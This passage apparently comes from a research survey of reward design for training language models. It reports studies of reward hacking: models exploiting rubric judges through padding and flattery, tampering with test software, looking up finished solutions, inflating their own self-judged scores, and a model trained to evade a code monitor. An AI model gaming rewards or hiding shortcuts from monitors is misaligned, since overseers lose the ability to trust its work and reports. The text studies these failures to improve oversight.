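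The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends the gate for secondary goals, such as the quality of reasoning, wherever tests are available. But if every attempt in a group fails the gate, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) avoids this with partial credit. Its score for function gives a program 0.2 if the syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This helps a model whose programs often crash or print nothing, but a program that prints one irrelevant word still gets 0.6 out of 1.

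Multiplying the pass result by a quality score Q can also favor quality over correctness. An approach that passes 60% of the time with a quality of 0.9 averages a reward of 0.54, while one that passes 90% of the time with a quality of 0.5 averages only 0.45. With pass × (1 + Q)/2, the averages are 0.57 and 0.68, so the second approach scores higher, because a working program always gets at least half the reward. No gate can make up for weak tests, however, because a neatly written lookup table that passes them gets full credit for its style.

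### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Many qualities have no test or analyser, so developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

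They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. If *w_k* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *g_k* is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ_k w_k·g_k / Σ_k w_k

One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but took no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

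| Judge in training | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

Some of the rise could have a harmless cause: once a model stops improving, real new successes become rare, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the new credit. But the weaker judge's scores also kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with doctor-written rubrics, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

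The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required statement, or was only loosely related to the topic. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug's dose and the reason for it, an answer with only the dose might get full credit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the known ways to exploit such judges. It also builds a testbed that gives the judge known biases to study how they lead to exploitation.

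### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

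The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or other faults. Longer answers can satisfy more of the criteria for what to contain, and the answers did become longer and include more false claims. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be misleading.

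The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench to the end of the run, but this is weak evidence that its answers got better overall. HealthBench has a similar bias, since 76% of its weight is on things to include. The panel's verdicts without rubrics also come from language models, and the researchers ran each configuration only once. They did not test whether putting more weight on avoiding faults would prevent the decline. That test would be the most useful next experiment.

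### Partial credit from a checklist

A checklist is a simpler rubric in which each item counts equally, so the reward is the fraction of items a response meets. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls training on this reward Soft-RLVR. One of its examples asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris that do not use the word "travel". A response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3, whereas a strict verifier would give it 0.

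The benefit is a less noisy reward. If the judge makes independent errors on *K* items, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). The drawback is that an incomplete response earns credit. Dash and colleagues measured how often GPT-OSS-20B judged correctly, both item by item and with a single verdict on the whole response. For a task with three requirements, their figures imply the following:

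| | Checklist | Single verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward if all three requirements are met | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Average reward if two are met | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation when two are met | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The checklist rewards the incomplete response too highly. However, GRPO compares attempts with one another, so the difference between the average rewards matters more than how high they are. The checklist separates the two responses slightly better, by 0.20 compared with 0.14, and with less than half the noise. A model may still drop a difficult requirement to secure the easy ones. The self-judging version of the method reduces this risk by scaling down the reward for any response that misses an item.

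Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B on 56,339 prompts, using checklists written by DeepSeek-R1. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, rose from 73.9% to 84.2% when GPT-OSS-20B judged responses against the checklists, and to 85.0% when GPT-OSS-120B did. When the judge instead gave a single verdict on the whole response, the model scored 80.8% with the smaller judge and 85.6% with the larger one, so the checklists helped mainly when the judge was weak. Training with exact rules instead of a judge raised the score to 88.9%.

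Checklist quality also mattered. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, the model reached 75.1% with checklists it had written itself, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. Scores on mathematics, which the training did not include, held steady or rose slightly. IFEval can confirm that a response has three bullet points, but it does not measure the quality of their content.

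Training failed when the same model wrote the responses and judged them without safeguards. The model could raise its reward by approving more of its own work, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% in 400 steps. With labelled examples to keep its judgments accurate and a penalty for approving items in failed responses, its score reached 77.0%, a small gain over the starting model.

### Why a verifier may need rebuilding

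*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward can keep working as a model improves. A verifier should be practical to run at training scale, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, and the team finds that most have only two of these qualities. Unit tests are practical and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what people want. Language-model judges are practical and cover more but are easier to exploit. Human experts are faithful and hard to exploit but too slow and expensive.

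The team's evidence includes a study of Qwen-Turbo on software repairs. During training, the model looked up a finished solution in only 4.3% of its attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. When it tampered with the testing software, 41% of attempts passed. Selection for passing attempts should therefore have made looking up solutions more common and tampering rarer.

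The team added a monitor that looked for shortcuts in the full record of each attempt and reduced the reward when it found one. At intervals, a reviewing agent read new attempts to find shortcuts the monitor did not yet cover, and the team added recurring ones to its list. The averages on three versions of SWE-bench were:

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
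| Passed, with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the worse model. But the same monitor both penalised and counted the shortcuts. It would count any shortcut it could not recognise as an honest success, and training against it strengthened the incentive to learn such shortcuts.

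The team had similar trouble with judges of web pages. When a judge scored pages from only their code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this. Giving a judge more rules did not always help either. For an agent that reviews whole projects, successive improvements to the instructions raised its success at picking the best candidate from 58% to 67%, but a longer list of rules then lowered it to 60%.

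These results show that particular verifiers needed repair during training, but not that every fixed verifier fails as models improve, because the team did not compare models of increasing ability under the same reward. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar comparison on models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the weaker judge on medical questions, the rejected share of new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. Larger models in this range were no more prone to exploiting the judge, whereas Rajan's newer attacker broke far more test suites than the older one.

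### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training to make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor. The reward does not include any monitor's verdict. It measures how much a piece of reasoning helps to predict the output that follows it. For a prompt *x*, the model writes *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*, and pair *i* earns

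r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ) ]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three other attempts' reasoning. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or 1.07. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning did nothing to determine which answer the model gave.

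A model could raise this score by inventing a private code in its reasoning. The method therefore penalises the model when a given piece of reasoning leads to different outputs than it would have in the starting model, so that words keep roughly their original meanings. It also focuses on the least informative reasoning, because a good average could hide a few attempts whose reasoning reveals nothing.

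In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow, according to a language-model judge. On difficult science questions, a second training stage recovered 56% of the lost quality and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the quality and kept about 73% of the reduction.

A more demanding experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. Hidden tests showed which of its programs were hacks.

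| Model | Hacks | Programs that really worked | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms on other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new stage | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After it, without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After it, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The full method made hacks rarer and easier to detect, although the monitor still missed more than 60% of them. The new reward did not score correctness, so the rise in working programs was an improvement in an unscored property. Anwar and colleagues explain that the model can either reveal what it was already doing or switch to a different way of solving the task, and that the objective favours neither.

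The reward also has gaps. Invalid reasoning can predict an output perfectly, and a model could score well by writing its answer in the reasoning without explaining it. If every attempt at a question gives the same output, the reward is close to zero however good the reasoning is.

### Should some properties stay unscored?

Training against a measurement can make that measurement unreliable. The starting model in the last experiment had learned to evade a monitor, so developers who relied on that monitor would have seen almost no cheating.

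A measurement that stays out of the reward can still reveal such problems, which is why Kadam recommends keeping at least one measure of each quality out of training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the training reward rose almost to the end, giving no reason to stop, while the panel's scores peaked much earlier. They also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They let the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing it. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. Nobody has tested whether it would remain informative as part of the reward.

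The case against leaving a property out of the reward is that measuring it alone does not improve it. Without a score for edit size, Damani and colleagues' model rewrote whole programs, and tracking the growth of its edits would not have made its fixes easier to review. Developers also act on what they measure, so if they keep the best of ten versions of a model according to a held-back test, they are selecting for that test, although far more weakly than thousands of training updates would.

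One compromise is to put one measure of a property in the reward and hold back another for evaluation. This works best when the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. Kadam's training reward used analysers, while the held-back measures included working attacks and human ratings, so the lack of a clear gain on the held-back measures was informative. A second language model is a weaker safeguard. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, and if one scores a bad answer too highly, the other may well do the same.

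Reasoning is the hardest case for this compromise because every monitor reads the same text. A model that learns to hide a shortcut from one monitor may hide it from the rest, and there may be no independent record of what it was trying to do. By contrast, a model can reduce its edit size or its count of deleted files only by changing less. The argument for keeping a check out of the reward is therefore much stronger for reasoning than for side effects that a program can count directly.
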